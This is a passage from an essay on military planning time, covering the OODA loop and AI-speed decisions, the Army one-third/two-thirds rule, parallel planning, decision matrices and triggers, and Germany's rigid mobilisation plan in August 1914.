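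A supporter of Boyd could answer that Epaminondas won through better orientation, but this makes the theory very hard to test. In his example of the deception, Spinney writes that Boyd would have credited the slower side with the quicker loop, because it controlled the pace of events. If a slow side's victory can confirm the theory as well as a fast side's, no battle can count against it. A proper test would measure how long each side took to decide, without regard to who won, and then compare sides that were otherwise alike.

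The trial of the two prototypes came closer to a test, since the teams had to commit themselves before they saw the flight data. But it compared aircraft rather than decisions, and Boyd came up with his explanation after he knew the result. In Korea, by his own account, the American pilots also had better training and a better view, so we can't tell from their success how much speed alone helped.

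*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) describes a wargame that the research organisation RAND ran in 2020. The game suggested that decisions at machine speed could make a crisis escalate faster, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals of restraint. This result comes from a single game, and it concerns how speed may harm both sides rather than whether the faster side wins.

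All of this is weak support for a general rule that the faster side wins. The evidence that haste does harm is stronger, at least in office work. The patent examiners in Frakes and Wasserman's study searched less and granted more patents when they had less time.

### The same argument for AI

Military planners have used the loop to justify new technology before. In 1996 the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in *Joint Vision 2010* that American forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance". Price writes that the loop now underpins Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Defense Department's effort to link sensors and commanders across the armed services. AI fits this thinking because it is expected to shorten every part of the cycle.

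In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) make a more careful case about contests over what people believe, in which AI helps to spread information and influence. They argue that beliefs may now shift so quickly that what a headquarters observed at the start of a cycle is wrong by the end. But if it slows down to understand better, it may miss its opportunity. They conclude that commanders need speed and also need to keep their understanding in step with events, which they call temporal synchronization. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

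Under the formula from the Blue and Red example, deciding faster does not always help. If opinion in a city changes every three hours, a headquarters that cuts its decision cycle from twelve hours to six is still always late, and it would benefit only by getting below three. It might do better to adopt a policy that depends less on the latest rumour, such as admitting mistakes promptly.

Daniels had already objected to the simpler argument for AI. He warned that leaders may assume their adversary sees the situation as they do, and that acting fast can increase the harm from bad information, which an enemy will try to supply. AI has improved a lot since 2021, so his doubts about image recognition matter less now. His point about timing would apply even to a perfect machine, because a side can go through its own loop so fast that its actions no longer relate to what the adversary is doing.

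A commander doesn't have to decide faster just because her staff can plan faster. Suppose an AI tool cuts the staff's work from 90 minutes to ten. Blue's commander could keep her 30 minutes of reading and shorten the cycle from two hours to 40 minutes, or keep the two-hour cycle and read for 110 minutes. Against an enemy who moves every six hours, the shorter cycle would raise the share of her actions that still fit the situation from 67 to 89 per cent, which may be worth having. If the enemy moves once a week, the share is already about 99 per cent with the two-hour cycle, and she should take the time to read.

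### Whether there is a race at all

A commander who feels she is in a race with the enemy should try to name something the enemy could do before she acts that would make her plan worse. If neither she nor her intelligence officer can name anything, the urgency comes from something else. She may still have a good reason to hurry, such as wounded soldiers or a falling tide, but deciding faster would not help her outpace the enemy.

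If she can name something, she needs to know how soon it could happen and how long the facts behind her plan will hold, which may be days for the depth of a river but minutes for the position of a tank company. She should also ask when she will see the results of her last action, and whether deciding or moving is causing the delay. Slowing the opponent or extending the deadline will sometimes be easier than deciding sooner.

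At 5:30 the brigade commander could have asked her intelligence officer when the enemy's reserve could reach the northern bank. If the answer was 9:00 and the crossing took two hours, she was racing the enemy and had to start by 7:00. To use the hour between 6:00 and 7:00, she would have needed her superiors to change the schedule for the bridging equipment. If the reserve was two days away, the only time pressure on her at 5:30 came from the neighbouring brigade's engineers.

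## Sharing out planning time: the one-third/two-thirds rule and parallel planning

The brigade commander had only half an hour with the plan partly because her staff had spent two days on it. Her subordinates may have been even worse off. If division headquarters ordered the crossing just as she left for the front, and it was due to begin at noon on the day she signed, the brigade had 54 hours. Her staff used 48 of them, leaving the battalion, company and platoon leaders six hours between them to make their own plans, explain them to their soldiers and rehearse.

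To prevent this, the U.S. Army has a rule of thumb that a headquarters should use at most a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to the units below it. Under this rule, the brigade's order would have been due after 18 hours, while its commander was still at the front, so she would have had to come back early or decide on the crossing site by radio.

### A third for the headquarters

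The rule appears in the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014). When a mission arrives, the commander and staff estimate how much time they have, and the commander reserves at least two-thirds of it for subordinates to plan and prepare. Preparation includes reconnaissance, rehearsals, inspections and the move to the starting point. The chief of staff then divides the headquarters' third among its planning steps.

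The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the planning chapters of the older manual. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, described the change as a way to give planners a single reference. Army writers still treat the one-third/two-thirds rule as binding. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning in a Time Constrained Environment*, tells company commanders to keep to it as far as possible, even when the deadline is only a few hours away.

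It is unclear who first chose a third, but the thinking behind the rule goes back at least to 1997. The U.S. Army's staff manual of that year, *Staff Organization and Operations*, had a planning chart with three warning orders. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, quotes the manual's advice to balance the desire for detailed planning against the need for immediate action. The Army repeated that advice almost word for word in 2014.

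One-third is the maximum, and small units often do better to use much less. In the 2014 manual's sample schedule, an infantry company hears from its battalion at 9:00 and must carry out its mission 21 hours later, at 6:00 the next morning. The company commander could take a third of that time and work until 16:00, but issues the company order at 13:30. The platoons issue their own orders at 16:30, rehearse at 19:00, hold inspections at 21:00 and start moving at 2:00. If the commander had waited until 16:00 and the platoons had still needed three hours for their orders, they would have finished at 19:00, just as rehearsals were supposed to begin.

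### Four headquarters in a row

The rule matters most when several headquarters plan one after another, because each can divide only the time left by the one above. A division commands brigades, which command battalions, which command companies, which command platoons of a few dozen soldiers. If the division has 72 hours and each headquarters waits for a finished order before planning, the time shrinks as follows.

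| Headquarters | Left after it plans, if each takes a third | Left after it plans, if each takes half |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| Brigade | 32 hours | 18 hours |
| Battalion | 21.3 hours | 9 hours |
| Company | 14.2 hours | 4.5 hours |

The platoons get whatever is in the last row. In general, if *n* headquarters each take a fraction *f* of the time that reaches them, the lowest level gets

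T × (1 − f)ⁿ

out of the original *T* hours. Taking half instead of a third may seem a modest excess, but when all four headquarters do it, the platoons lose more than two-thirds of their time.

The platoons lose the same amount of time whichever headquarters takes half of its available time instead of a third. If only the division does so, it uses 12 extra hours. If only the company does, it uses about 3.6 extra hours. In both cases the platoons get 10.7 hours instead of 14.2, because the headquarters between the division and the platoons absorb most of the division's overrun by shortening their own planning.

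Headquarters do have a good reason to overrun their third of the time. Pitts, a retired colonel who coached units at the Army's training area in Hohenfels, Germany, observes that gaps in a plan get harder to fix as time passes. A commander can easily correct one when the staff first presents a course of action, but correcting it at the rehearsal is awkward, and during the fight it may be too late. A division that cuts its planning short to stay within 24 hours may pass down a mistake that everyone below then builds on. But some mistakes come to light only when the people who will do the job begin to plan it, so a late order delays their discovery.

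The rule also limits the decision-maker, because her time to examine the plan comes out of the same third as her staff's time to write it. Pitts cites a proposal in the U.S. Army's 2022 manual to spend 30 per cent of the available time on analysing the mission and 20 per cent on developing courses of action. A brigade with 16 hours would spend nearly five on the first and just over three on the second. The other eight would have to cover the war game, the comparison of courses of action, the commander's decision and the writing of the order. If the commander wants several hours to examine a finished plan, her staff will have to finish sooner, so it usually makes more sense for her to take part while they plan.

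### Planning at the same time

In parallel planning, headquarters at several levels of command plan at the same time instead of one after another. Each uses warning orders to pass on what it knows before its own plan is complete.

Ideally, a battalion or larger headquarters sends at least three warning orders. It sends the first when it receives the mission, giving at least the type of operation, the general location, the timetable and any movement or scouting that should start at once. It sends another when the staff has finished analysing the mission, and another when the commander has approved a course of action. Even a very incomplete warning order is useful. A platoon that knows only that it will carry out an ambush at some point in the next 24 hours can start checking weapons and practising.

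The timeline below applies this to the same 72 hours. It assumes that every headquarters has as much planning to do as before, but that the brigade, battalion and company can each do half of it before the order from above arrives.

| Hour | What happens | What the units below can start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Division sends its first warning order | Brigades collect maps and reports and warn their battalions; by hour 4 the platoons are checking vehicles and practising standard drills |
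| 7 | Division finishes its mission analysis and sends a second warning order | Brigades analyse their own part; battalions send out scouts |
| 18 | Division's commander chooses a course of action; third warning order | Brigades develop courses of action; battalions and companies make tentative plans |
| 24 | Division issues its order | Brigades check their drafts against it and finish them |
| 32 | Brigades issue their orders | Battalions do the same |
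| 37 | Battalions issue their orders | Companies do the same |
| 41 | Companies issue their orders | Platoons have 31 hours to plan, rehearse, inspect and move |

The platoons now have 31 hours instead of 14, without anyone having to plan faster. If the lower headquarters could do only a quarter of their work early, the platoons would still get almost 23 hours.

Parallel planning also gives subordinates some influence over their headquarters' plan. *Making Good Decisions on Time* (McDonald and Sprang, 2022) notes that units which plan alongside their headquarters can fill gaps in its information and send comments up while it is still planning. A battalion whose scouts find soft ground on the northern bank can report this before the brigade commander chooses a site. If the battalion waited for the finished order, the same report would be a reason to rewrite it.

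The commander has to give guidance worth passing on. From the Green Notebook's *Commander’s Focus Areas for Large Scale Combat Operations* (2022) recommends that commanders give guidance at least once before the staff develops courses of action, and notes that publishing it can let subordinate units plan in parallel. This takes little effort from the commander, but she has to decide some things early. When secrecy or the pace of events makes it impractical to send every warning order, subordinates have to start from existing plans and their own guesses.

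### Shortcuts for short deadlines

Even with parallel planning, a headquarters may have too little time for the full process, in which case it can examine fewer courses of action. The Army uses the full process when there is time to study two or more, and the leaders of small units often develop only one. Dropping an option saves the staff a round of drafting and war-gaming, but it also gives influence to whoever drops it. If the staff discards two of its four ideas before the commander sees any of them, she loses influence to the planners and may never learn what she missed. She can keep the choice by picking two from rough sketches in ten minutes, which saves the staff nearly as much work.

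The commander can also choose one course of action herself and tell the staff to work out the details, which officers call a directed course of action. This gives her more influence relative to her staff, because she makes the proposal. The brigade commander could have called on the first evening and directed a crossing in the south, and her staff would have spent two days making the southern site work. But they would have had no reason to survey the north, so she might never have found out that it was better. Any officer who doubted the southern site would have had to contradict the commander's idea, which is harder than recommending another option from a list.

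McDonald and Sprang, who were observers at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, accept that a directed course of action saves time. But they think it works well only when the enemy behaves as the plan expects, and find that plans built from one friendly and one enemy course of action often lack flexibility. They recommend testing the plan against several enemy courses of action laid over each other on the map. This makes up for part of what the commander lost by not comparing several friendly courses. For example, it can show that a southern crossing would fail if the enemy's reserve came by the river road, but it can't show that a northern crossing would have succeeded.

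A shorter war game favours the officers who wrote the scheme for moving and fighting, because fewer people get to challenge it. The officer who plays the enemy loses influence, and so do the specialists in supply, communications and medical care, whose problems often emerge during the war game. Pitts describes how a command post can then lose contact with its companies near the objective because nobody planned to move it or its radio relay forward, and how mortar crews can fire all their ammunition because nobody decided when the next load should set out.

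A long war game can be just as uninformative. McDonald and Sprang say staffs usually play the enemy in a way that supports the plan they have already chosen. Pitts describes sessions in the middle of the night in which the participants soon answer "no change" at every turn. The staff would probably learn more from spending an hour on the two most dangerous moments, with somebody seriously trying to beat the plan.

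Rehearsed standard plays can save even more time. Perez illustrates them with a fictional infantry company that has to move in three hours. Its commander, Captain Decker, plans for one hour. In the first five minutes he radios a warning order that the company will advance to find the enemy, probably with two platoons in front and one behind. Everyone knows this formation from training, and the company's written procedures list the rehearsals for it, so the crews can start practising at once. Decker then spends 25 minutes on a tentative plan, 20 on completing it with his leaders and 10 on issuing the order.

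During that hour, two of the platoon leaders each work out what the enemy might do, the third updates the study of the terrain, and Decker's second-in-command plans the supplies. The platoons can use 175 of the 180 minutes, instead of the 120 they would have if they waited for the order, though their leaders spend part of the first hour working for the company. Influence shifts to the junior leaders who run rehearsals without supervision and to the people who wrote and taught the plays, as it does to those who shape the trained habits in Boyd's OODA loop. Decker loses the freedom to use a formation that nobody has practised. Perez offers the schedule as a method to follow, not as the result of a trial.

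Standard plays work less well at higher levels of command. Pitts thinks that nearly everything a platoon does is a drill and that a company commander mostly puts platoon drills in the right order. A battalion has to decide where and when each company acts and how this fits with the artillery and the neighbouring units, and it can't settle these things in advance with a drill.

A headquarters may also issue a plan before it is complete. Campbell and Fujinaka (2025), in *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning*, draw on a large exercise for division staffs. They argue that when a complete plan would arrive too late, one that is 70 per cent complete may work if subordinates have time to refine it. Subordinates gain influence because they complete the plan.

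It matters a great deal which 30 per cent is missing. Pitts once watched a British commander issue an order that contained only his intent. His two tank companies attacked hard, as he wanted, but too far apart to support each other, and the enemy defeated them one at a time. Pitts's rule is that a headquarters should let subordinates plan whatever happens entirely within their own areas, but has to settle the details itself when two subordinates are involved, such as when they have to use the same road.

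### When a draft becomes hard to change

Parallel planning can waste work, which the timeline above does not show. The lower headquarters base their plans on a draft that the commander has not yet approved. If she changes it, they have to throw away some of their work, and the longer they have been planning, the more they lose.

In the river example, the staff might tell three battalions that the crossing will probably be in the north. Each battalion puts six people to work on its plan. A third of this work, such as checking ammunition and vehicles, would be useful at either site, and the rest only in the north. The table shows what happens if the commander then prefers the south.

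| Time since the draft went out | Staff-hours spent | Staff-hours wasted by a change | Time needed to redo the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 12 | 40 minutes |
| 6 hours | 108 | 72 | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 216 | 144 | 8 hours |

The commander should ignore the staff-hours already spent, since she can't get them back, but she does have to consider the last column. If the battalions must issue their orders in six hours, she can still move the crossing south if the draft is six hours old, but not if it is 12 hours old. By then the northern site is the only one the battalions can be ready for, even though nobody has approved it.

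The staff then has much the same advantage as the Oregon school boards, whose voters accepted larger budgets when refusing would leave them worse off. Planners who want the north could exploit this by sending detailed drafts down early, though early drafts will have the same effect even when planners only want to give the battalions more time.

There is little evidence about how often commanders keep poor drafts to avoid the delay of changing them. The U.S. Army acknowledges in its 2014 manual that a final order may change a subordinate's tasks enough to require more planning and reconnaissance, but this shows only that changes take time. Parallel planning may even make poor drafts less common, because subordinates report problems sooner. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether those reports reach the commander while she can still use them.

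A headquarters can reduce the work lost to a change of plan by choosing what to send first. If the first warning order tells the battalions to prepare for a crossing somewhere on a ten-kilometre stretch and to scout both sites, most of the early work will be useful wherever the bridge goes. If two-thirds of the work is useful at either site instead of one-third, a change after six hours would waste two hours of the battalions' work instead of four. The commander can also decide the site before anything else, because that choice affects everyone else's work. It helps if each warning order states which parts are firm and when she expects to decide the others.

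### What training centres have found

The U.S. Army sends units to large training centres, where they fight a practice enemy while experienced officers watch. In the 1990s, RAND studied one of these centres, the National Training Center in the California desert. Grossman (1994), in *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, concluded that battalion staffs struggled to produce adequate plans, manage the preparation for battle and influence the fight once it began. He recommended better training at home and digital tools for planning.

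Hallmark and Crowley (1997), in *Company Performance at the National Training Center*, looked one level lower and found that companies could manage basic but not complex planning, and planned better than they executed. This gives the rule some indirect support, because an extra hour of rehearsal may help companies more than an extra hour of planning at battalion headquarters. But poor execution can also come from a lack of skill, which changing the timetable would not fix.

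Recent observers blame inexperience more than the deadline. According to Pitts, the staffs he coached had always just formed and were going through the full planning process for the first or second time. They worked slowly, tried to skip steps and produced plans without enough detail, which "consistently denied" their subordinates the two-thirds of the time that the rule gives them. Pitts makes the most direct statement about compliance with the rule, but it is one observer's judgment, and he does not say how many headquarters overran or by how much.

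Scott (2024) writes in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* that in an inexperienced battalion staff, planning typically falls to one main planner, who concentrates on movement and manoeuvre. That planner may then have more real authority over the operation than anyone else in the battalion, including the commander who signs the order.

Larger headquarters also lose time to their meeting schedules. In its observations from exercises in the 2023 fiscal year, the U.S. Army criticises units for sticking rigidly to schedules they had set themselves. If a plan is ready at noon but the meeting to approve it is at 18:00, subordinates lose six hours for no benefit.

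A division normally has one group of planners working three to five days ahead, a second working one to three days ahead, and a third running the current fight. Campbell and Fujinaka report that when events speed up, all three tend to be drawn into the current fight, and they call this the most common way the arrangement breaks down. The staff then reacts to events and makes decisions late, which presumably gives the brigades less warning. They advise the group running the current fight to handle more changes itself, by radio, so that the other two can go back to planning ahead.

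Commanders can sometimes make up for a weak staff by helping with its work. In From the Green Notebook's *Saber Junction 25* (2026), a regimental commander recalls waking up during an exercise to find the enemy inside the perimeter. The commander concluded that commanders are usually their unit's most experienced staff officers and sometimes have to work through the basics with the staff, but can't keep doing so without neglecting the work that only a commander can do.

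More time does not guarantee a better plan. Pitts observed an airborne battalion whose plan to seize an airfield covered the parachute drop in detail, but after that showed little more than a route to the airfield with a circle around it. The staff had written it weeks earlier, and an experienced commander had approved it. After the exercise, Pitts asked them to draw the plan they wished they had used, and they produced a much better one in 15 minutes. By then they knew what had gone wrong, so those 15 minutes do not fairly reflect how long good planning takes.

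Headquarters probably break the rule often, but this evidence does not show how much harm that does. A training centre could find out by recording when each headquarters received its mission and issued its order, and comparing these times with how well the units below it performed. It would have to account for staff quality, since good staffs tend to finish early and also write better plans. The fairest comparison would be to give similar staffs different deadlines for issuing their orders.

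### When a rehearsal becomes a planning meeting

A commander can often tell at the rehearsal that subordinates had too little time to plan. By then, each should have a finished plan and be able to walk through it on a model of the ground. McDonald and Sprang warn that when subordinates have not finished their own planning, the rehearsal quickly turns into a war game in which they sort out conflicts between their plans. The unit then does some of the planning it missed but loses the practice.

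Pitts saw this happen to a battalion that was about to attack a town at night, with four companies using the same route. When the commander asked for final questions, one company commander asked about the order of march into the objective. The senior officers looked at each other, quickly worked out an answer and left. The four company commanders, all captains, stayed behind, discussed other large gaps in the plan and divided up the town among themselves, although nobody had delegated authority over the attack to them. The battalion's leaders did not hear about this, so they did not know how their battalion would take the objective.

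The captains may have divided the town sensibly, since they knew their companies best. But the battalion commander had not heard about the arrangement, so he could not correct a mistake in it or send the reserve to the right street. He could have found the gaps earlier by asking each of the captains, a few hours before the rehearsal, what they could not yet plan and whose decision they were waiting for. At least one of them would probably have mentioned the order of march.

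## Writing options and triggers in advance

The four captains divided up the town just before the attack, although anyone could have foreseen that four companies on one route would need to know who went where. Some decisions have to wait for facts, but a staff can often tell days ahead that a decision is coming, what it will depend on and what the main choices will be. It can work out those choices while it has time, so the commander only has to choose the one that fits later.

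Armies organise this work around decision points, the places or moments at which the commander expects to have to choose, such as when the enemy's reserve reaches a crossroads and must turn north or south. If she waits until the reserve is well past the crossroads, she may no longer have time for some of her options. One option may be a branch, an alternative within the current plan, such as crossing the river in the south instead of the north. Planners also write sequels, which cover what to do after the operation, such as pursuing a beaten enemy or defending the far bank against a counterattack.

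Staff officers list the decision points in a table called the decision support matrix. Each row normally gives the action, the enemy and friendly conditions that would justify it, and the place. The officer who runs the war game starts with a blank table and adds a row whenever play reaches a moment when the commander would have to choose. McDonald and Sprang advise staffs to keep playing until the plan fails, because scouts in the real operation should look for the circumstances in which it failed.

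Branches can also change which plan the commander prefers. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* includes the matrix, branches and sequels among the papers she should have when she compares courses of action. If the northern crossing is slightly better when all goes well, but only the southern one lets her change sites, she may reasonably choose the southern one.

The American armed forces use the same terms for whole wars. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* treats contingency plans as branches and sequels to the campaign plans that guide daily operations. It also requires major commands to give the Secretary of Defense several feasible options and point out the strategic risks.

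### One entry in full

Suppose the brigade's staff had surveyed both crossing sites before the commander signed the order to cross in the north at 5:56. Her soldiers are due to start crossing at noon, and the enemy's tank reserve could still drive to either site. The staff's entry for switching to the south might look like this.

| Part of the entry | What the staff writes |
|---|---|
| Condition | Ten or more enemy tanks pass the mill crossroads on the road to the northern site |
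| Who observes it | The scout team on the hill above the mill, with a drone as backup |
| Latest time the information is useful | 8:00 |
| Action | Move the bridging equipment and the leading battalion south, and cross there at noon |
| Who confirms | The brigade commander, or her deputy if she can't be reached within five minutes |
| Limits | Only one battalion moves until the engineers report that the southern bank is still firm |
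| Expiry | Noon today, or earlier if the river rises by half a metre |

The staff finds the latest useful time for the scouts' report by working backwards from the noon crossing. The engineers need two hours to drive the equipment south and 90 minutes to build the bridge. Confirming the report takes ten minutes and sending out new orders takes 20. That makes four hours, so a report after 8:00 can't lead to a southern crossing at noon. The scouts should keep watching, but a later report would require a different decision, such as whether to delay the crossing.

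The condition has to be something the scouts can see. A corporal on a hill can count tanks, but "if the reserve threatens the northern site" would require the corporal to judge the enemy's intentions. The drawback is that nine tanks, or 30 on a farm track, could wreck the crossing without meeting the condition. If the commander hears of them, she can still switch sites on her own judgment.

Each entry also takes up scouts, drones and attention. McDonald and Sprang recommend having a main and a backup source for every piece of information a decision depends on, and limiting the number of decisions so that there are enough sources. With a total of six scout teams and drones, the brigade could watch for only three conditions in different places if each needed a main and a backup source.

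Army matrices don't always include limits or an expiry date, and may not need them for an operation that ends the same day. Limits and expiry dates matter more for a plan that will be stored for years, because the officer who eventually uses it may not know what its writers assumed.

### Written, approved or automatic

"We have a plan for that" can mean three different things. Somebody may have written an option that the decision-maker has never read. The decision-maker may have approved it for use if someone orders it. Or she may have agreed that it will start without a further order when its trigger, an observable condition fixed in advance, is met.

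| State of the option | What the decision-maker has already settled | What must happen before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Nothing | She examines it, approves it and orders it |
| Approved for use on order | That the content is acceptable | A named person decides that the moment has come |
| Automatic | The content and the moment | Someone, or a machine, reports the condition |

The entry for the southern site is approved for use on order, which means the commander or her deputy has to confirm it. If the staff deleted the confirmation requirement, the option would become automatic. The brigade would save the ten minutes allowed for confirmation and could act on a report as late as 8:10. But it would then send the bridge south on the scouts' report alone, and an enemy who learned of the trigger could cause that move by driving ten tanks past the mill.

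False reports are a particular problem when the condition is rare. Suppose it occurs on ten mornings in 1,000, and an observer is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not it has occurred. He will report it correctly nine or ten times and wrongly about 50 times, so only about 16 per cent of his reports will be true. If a second, equally accurate and independent observer has to agree, about 78 per cent of the confirmed reports will be true. But the two will miss about one real case in ten, where a single observer would have missed one in 20.

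People who confuse these states may overestimate or underestimate how ready an option is. A minister who thinks she has an approved option, when officials have only a draft, will lose hours to legal checks she assumed were complete. A commander who thinks an option is waiting for her order, when her subordinates consider it automatic, may find out only after they have acted.

McDonald and Sprang suggest using automatic options for decisions the commander is comfortable delegating, given the risk. Staffs would identify these decisions and turn them into triggers, leaving the commander with fewer decisions to make and more time for each. Whether an option is automatic or still needs an order also matters for standing permissions to subordinates and for prepared nuclear strike options, where a mistake about who still has to give an order could be far more serious.

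A single plan can combine these states. An attack may need a commander's order to start, after which the artillery fires and the tanks move at fixed times unless somebody stops them. Before giving the order, she should find out which later steps it will set off.

### When deciding ahead pays

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can set a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour, or they can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed and let a court decide afterwards whether they did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the speed limit a rule because lawmakers decide what it requires before people act. He calls the requirement to be reasonable a standard because what it requires is decided afterwards. Rules usually take more resources to write, while standards take more to interpret and apply.

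The value of a prepared option, like that of a rule, therefore depends heavily on how often it is used. Lawmakers write a rule once, but drivers and courts save effort every time they apply it. Suppose a port's staff spends 200 hours writing a procedure for closing the harbour in a storm, and the procedure saves ten staff-hours each time. The staff recovers the 200 hours after 20 storms, which takes five years at four storms a year. If the staff also spends 20 hours a year keeping the procedure up to date, it takes ten years.

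The point of planning for a rare disaster is to save time during the emergency. If the port counted only the staff-hours saved, it would never write such a plan. A 200-hour plan for evacuating the town after a chemical leak may go out of date before anyone uses it, and a single use would save only ten staff-hours. But suppose the plan would start the evacuation three hours sooner and there is a 10 per cent chance of a leak while it is current. It would then save an average of 18 minutes of emergency time, which works out at about 660 staff-hours for each hour gained. That is worthwhile if an hour's delay could kill dozens of people. If the chance were one in 1,000, each hour gained would take about 67,000 staff-hours, and the port could probably save more lives by inspecting its tanks.

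These figures assume that the plan fits the emergency. If it fits only half the time, and the staff otherwise wastes an hour discovering that it doesn't, the average saving falls from three hours to one. A staff can lower this risk by leaving some details open until it has more information. It might arrange evacuation routes and bus contracts in advance, but choose the direction once it knows which way the wind is blowing.

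Kaplow also treats how detailed a legal command is as a separate question from when lawmakers decide its content. Both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. A simple rule is easier to apply, but it covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. The ten-tank condition is a simple rule. The staff could make it more accurate by adding the type of tank, the speed and the weather, but the scouts would then have more to check before 8:00.

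A rule can also help the people who have to act on it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when it takes them less effort to work out how it applies to what they are about to do. Battalion officers who know the ten-tank condition can prepare for a move south, but if they know only that the commander will switch sites "if necessary", each of them has to guess what she will consider necessary.

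### How many situations the plans can cover

Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the reserve moves, whether the river rises and whether the bridging equipment arrives, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. At 200 staff-hours per plan, planning for every combination would take 204,800 staff-hours, or nearly three years for a staff of 20 working ten hours a day. Ten more conditions would raise the number of combinations to over a million.

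Preparation can still be useful, because some situations are much more likely than others. Suppose each of the ten conditions independently has a 90 per cent chance of turning out as the main plan expects.

| Plans prepared | Number of plans | Chance that one fits exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Main plan only | 1 | 35% |
| Also one for each single surprise | 11 | 74% |
| Also one for each pair of surprises | 56 | 93% |
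| All combinations | 1,024 | 100% |

The first ten branches more than double the coverage, while the last 968 plans add only 7 percentage points. But if both outcomes of each condition were equally likely, the same 11 plans would fit only about 1 per cent of the time. A staff should therefore write branches when it has a fairly good idea of what will happen, and otherwise rely more on general preparation.

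Surprises also tend to come together. Heavy rain can raise the river, ground the drones and bog down the trucks on the same morning, so several surprises at once are more likely than the table suggests. The staff can partly account for this by treating the rain as one condition with several effects.

Many situations also call for the same response. If only three of the ten conditions affect what the brigade should do, it has eight cases to consider instead of 1,024. Some actions, such as halting, moving the bridge or pulling back across the river, would be useful in hundreds of situations. A unit that has practised them can combine them in ways nobody planned.

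For the remaining situations, McDonald and Sprang recommend preparing questions. When something unexpected happens, the commander first judges whether it calls for a new plan or only an adjustment. Each specialist then runs through a short list of questions, asking whether the unit's task still makes sense, whether the scouts should look somewhere else, when the guns can be ready, and whether the radio relay has to move. Each also considers what opportunities the event gives the enemy. The list doesn't supply answers, but it remains useful however many different situations arise.

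### Berlin, 1 August 1914

The German army prepared for war in 1914 in enormous detail, but for essentially one war. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* explains that Kaiser Wilhelm II formally commanded the army in wartime and had the right to declare war, though the Chancellor had to countersign. The General Staff drew up the mobilisation plan each year. Its chief was General Helmuth von Moltke, whose uncle of the same name had won the wars that united Germany.

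The plan, named after Moltke's predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen, was for a war against both France and Russia. Seven of Germany's eight armies would go west, with the main force advancing through Belgium, to beat France quickly and then turn on Russia, which was slower to mobilise. According to Peter Tsouras, a military historian writing on HistoryNet, each army corps needed 6,010 railcars, and thousands of officers worked to keep the mobilisation on schedule.

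On 1 August, with the mobilisation order already signed, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, reporting that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would guarantee French neutrality. Grey had made no such promise. The ambassador had misunderstood some vague remarks. But the Kaiser was delighted at the thought of fighting only Russia. He called Moltke back and told him, "We simply march the whole of our army to the east!"

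Moltke answered that it could not be done because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised." The Kaiser would end up with a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. He said the arrangements had taken a year to complete and nobody could change them now. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

Moltke eventually persuaded the Kaiser to let the trains run west as planned and to consider moving troops east afterwards. But the Kaiser forbade a division to enter Luxembourg, whose railways the army needed at once. A small party crossed the border before the order reached it. Late that evening a telegram from King George V made clear that Britain had offered nothing, and the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead.

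Tsouras blames Moltke for not mentioning that the General Staff had also prepared a plan for attacking in the east. But Moltke had stopped updating that plan in 1913. By August 1914 the staff had no current timetable for it, and the army had grown since. Only the western plan was ready for use on the Kaiser's order. Moltke was therefore largely right that the army couldn't carry out the eastern plan that night, but this was partly the result of his own decision the year before.

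General Hermann von Staab, who ran the railway department, learned of the conversation only after the war and took it as an insult. In a book published in 1925, he set out how he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east within ten days. The department's yearly exercises had included rerouting trains when lines were cut or the strategic situation changed.

Staab was defending his department's reputation and didn't have to run the trains, so his figures may be optimistic. Delivering a million men to stations in East Prussia is also easier than feeding them there for a month. Still, he and Moltke were answering different questions. Moltke explained why the Kaiser's proposal to send the whole army east was impossible, while Staab's scheme would have left three of the seven western armies where they were. If the Kaiser had asked how many men could go east, by what date, and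 who would know, someone might have consulted Staab.

A different answer might not have limited the war, although Tsouras suggests it could have. The British guarantee did not exist, so an army on its way east would have had an uncommitted and possibly hostile France behind it. But the Kaiser didn't know that when he asked, and nobody could offer him a current plan for a war only in the east.

Moltke had dropped the eastern plan because he expected France to fight in any case. His reasoning appears in a memorandum of 29 July to the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, published in English as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914). In it he predicted almost every step of the next few days. If Austria marched into Serbia, it would face Russia and have to mobilise the rest of its army. Germany would then have to mobilise in support of Austria. Russia would mobilise its remaining districts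 and call itself the victim, France would join its ally, and "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe" would begin. He concluded that Germany had to be ready to fight on two fronts, and he offered the Chancellor no plan for a war on one.

### Whether timetables drove the war

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". In the strongest version of his argument, a general war could start without any leader wanting one. Every continental power believed that it would lose if it mobilised late, and the railways allowed little improvisation. Germany was the most exposed, because it had to beat France before Russia was ready. Each step Russia took towards mobilisation used up some of that time. Germany could not mobilise and wait, because its army had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days to get through to France. So when Russia took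 a precaution over Serbia, the German generals faced a deadline, and the only way they had prepared to meet it was to attack France through Belgium.

The last days of July fit Taylor's account well. At 3:00 on the morning of 30 July, Bethmann demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Grey was offering to help Austria get satisfaction from Serbia, and on 31 July he was prepared to say that Britain would stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. But Russia had ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and the news probably reached Berlin before Grey had even drafted his offer. Moltke's memorandum also supports Taylor, since he warned that Germany's position was worsening daily while its neighbours prepared.

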